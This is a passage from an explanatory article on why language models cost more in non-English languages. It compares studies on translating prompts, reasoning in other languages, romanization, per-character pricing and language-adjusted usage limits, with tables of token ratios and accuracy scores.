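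Across all of Kang and Kim's tests, translating every question raised average accuracy from 44.9 to 55.4 percent and doubled the cost, mostly because the translator, GPT-4.1, costs 10 times as much as Qwen per input token and 40 times as much per output token. Qwen wrote about 9,200 tokens per problem with or without translation. Kang and Kim also trained a version of Qwen to request a translation only when it was likely to help. This version requested translations for a fifth of the questions and reached 54.4 percent accuracy. It cost 7 percent less than answering directly, partly because its reasoning was shorter.

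The effect of English input can depend heavily on the model. In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) found that it raised Qwen3-4B's score on a reading test in Urdu and Yoruba from 46 to 85 percent but left Llama 3.1 8B at 44. The Llama result is hard to understand because, if the whole test was in English, the model should have scored close to the 82 percent it reached with English versions of the high-resource languages.

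Most of these tests use questions first written in English, which favors translation. *CulturALL* (2026) uses questions tied to local culture, and the score on the English versions was 36.4 percent, about 8 percent below the score on the originals. Translation can easily lose the name of a dish, a form of address or a legal term that the answer depends on.

### Reasoning outside English

Several studies have tried to save tokens by making a model reason in a language other than English. Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025), in *EfficientXLang*, gave models math problems in English and told them to reason in one of seven other languages. DeepSeek R1 used fewer tokens on average in all seven than in English, with reductions ranging from 8 percent in Turkish and Hindi to 44 percent in Korean.

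This is consistent with the token premium, since a model that reasons in Spanish doesn't have to write the same content as it would in English. Dividing R1's token ratios by Serval's premiums for DeepSeek's tokenizer roughly estimates how much less it wrote.

| Relative to English | Tokens | Premium | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Spanish | 0.70 | 1.43 | 0.49 |
| Arabic | 0.72 | 1.70 | 0.42 |
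| Hindi | 0.92 | 2.90 | 0.32 |

The premiums come from news text, but formulas look the same in every language, so the true content ratios are higher. If half the English tokens were formulas, Hindi's ratio would be 0.47. In Goyal and Ray's tests, by contrast, Qwen3-8B did not shorten its German or Thai reasoning enough to offset the premium.

Ahuja and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o translate the reasoning into English. The translations were still shorter than reasoning written in English. In one example, a Qwen model simplifies the square root of 242. In English it double-checks the result and tries another factorization, while in Chinese it stops at the answer.

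Skipping such checks does no harm on easy problems, where R1's accuracy was 74 or 75 percent in every language. On the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, it scored 66 percent in English, 60 percent in Russian and 46 percent in Korean. The abstract's claim that accuracy is preserved therefore holds only for the easier problems. The study also lacks a comparison with English reasoning of the same length, so asking for shorter reasoning in English might save just as much.

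Models also often don't follow the instruction. The largest saving in the paper, 90 percent for a Qwen 2.5 model in Korean, means little because only 6 percent of that model's reasoning was in Korean. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, also reports that models switched back to another language.

*Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese runs took 0.98 to 1.28 times as many tokens as English ones, in tests of three models on up to 50 real software bugs. The tests checked a popular online claim that Chinese prompts save up to 40 percent of tokens in coding.

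Those ratios appear to come from an arithmetic mistake. For each model, multiplying the tokens per task by the number of tasks gives the same total in both languages, for example 14.94 million prompt tokens for MiniMax-2.7. That model's ratio of 1.28 is 50 English tasks divided by 39 Chinese ones. The other two models' ratios, 1.09 and 0.98, equal 50/46 and 48/49.

The paper's separate tokenizer counts are more useful. On 23 bug reports, Chinese took 0.92 times as many tokens as English on a GLM tokenizer and 1.15 times as many on GPT-4's. On Serval's news texts, the ratio similarly ranged from 0.95 to 1.40. Writing in Chinese can therefore save a few percent of tokens on some tokenizers, but only on the bug report, which is a tiny part of what a coding agent reads. All three models fixed a smaller share of the bugs when the reports were in Chinese (63 of 134 overall, compared with 82 of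 148 in English), though the gap could be chance.

### Writing in Latin letters

Romanization keeps the language but writes it in Latin letters. In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026) trained small encoder models on the same documents in the original script and in two romanized versions, one using only the 26 plain letters and one that kept accents and other marks. The table shows average scores on five tasks, such as identifying topics and names.

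| | Original script | Plain letters | With marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 80.3 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 81.0 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Russian | 81.8 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Chinese | 78.4 | 74.1 | 76.3 |

Chinese lost the most because many characters share a pronunciation. Japanese lost about 3 points when written in letters without marks and 1 point in letters with marks. The losses were larger when the model had to label single words than when it classified whole sentences, where context helps tell similar words apart.

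The savings are modest. With tokenizers that Ebing and colleagues trained on romanized text, writing in plain Latin letters reduced tokens per word by 7.0 percent in Arabic and 5.7 percent in Vietnamese. A 7 percent reduction would lower Arabic's premium on o200k from 1.43 to 1.33.

Romanization might have quite different effects with an existing tokenizer. Romanizing Hindi probably wouldn't reduce its token count on o200k, since the vocabulary already has many Hindi entries and the tokenizer might split the romanized words into more pieces. Khmer on Tekken is a better candidate for romanization, because a Khmer character can take three tokens and a plain Latin letter takes at most one.

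A chatbot also has to convert its romanized answer back into the original script, a step that an encoder doesn't need because it only labels text. In Vietnamese, *ma* (ghost), *má* (mother) and *mạ* (rice seedling) all become "ma" without tone marks, so the software would have to infer the word from context.

### Charging for characters or content

A provider could leave the text alone and change what it charges for. Using Petrov and colleagues' counts for GPT-4's tokenizer, the same content would cost this much relative to English:

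| | Arabic | Burmese | Shan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token | 3.04 | 11.70 | 15.05 |
| Price per character | 0.88 | 1.24 | 1.42 |
| Price per unit of content | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Charging by the character removes most of the gap for these languages, but the same content still takes more characters in some languages than in others. On Serval's news texts, customers would pay about 18 percent more for French than for English. The provider's computation would still depend on the number of tokens, and each Burmese token would bring in about a tenth as much revenue as an English one.

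To charge by content, a provider could divide the token count by the language's premium and raise the base price to cover the extra computation. Suppose a tenth of all content is in languages with a premium of 3. If costs follow token counts, the provider breaks even at a price of

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.2$$

times the old English price. English customers pay 20 percent more, and the others pay 60 percent less. A competitor that still charged by the token could then attract the English customers, and as they left, the flat price would have to rise toward 3.

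Google has charged by the character for language models as well as for text analysis. Its cloud platform priced Gemini 1.5 this way and switched to tokens with Gemini 2.0. No large provider appears to vary its developer prices by language. The monthly fee for a consumer subscription usually doesn't depend on the language a person writes in, but usage limits may still be based on tokens.

### Publishing costs and adjusting limits

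Publishing the differences would be much easier than removing them. Roy and colleagues recommend that developers list token counts by language in a model's documentation, along with how much content the context window holds in each. By their count, GPT-4o's 128,000-token window holds as much content in Yoruba as 54,000 tokens hold in English. They also want separate figures for technical subjects. The premium averaged 1.50 across their longer Bengali programming lessons, but 1.79 across those with little English mixed in.

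Token counts for a fixed text don't measure what the model does differently in each language. In *BabelArena* (2026), a test of AI agents, successful runs in low-resource languages used more tokens than English runs with the same number of turns and tool calls. Sapenov and Savelka found that Claude's answers to school exam questions cost 2.22 times as much in Thai as in English and were correct 5.1 percentage points less often. They therefore want benchmarks to report reasoning length as well as accuracy.

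Ren and colleagues propose dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate, which gives the expected cost of a solved task. For example, if Claude had answered 90 percent of the English questions correctly, a correct answer in Thai would cost about 2.35 times as much as one in English. Buyers could compare providers directly by their expected cost per solved task.

With published premiums, developers could also scale output limits by language, as Goyal and Ray did. A limit of 1,000 tokens in English would become 1,360 in French on o200k and about 6,800 in Amharic. Raising the limit costs nothing unless the model generates the extra tokens.

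Providers could adjust usage quotas in the same way. A quota of 30,000 output tokens per minute allows 60 English answers of 500 tokens each, but only 8 equivalent answers in a language with a token premium of 7. The provider would have to detect the language itself, because customers could otherwise label English text as Amharic to get a larger allowance. It would also have to count code separately, since code carries no premium.
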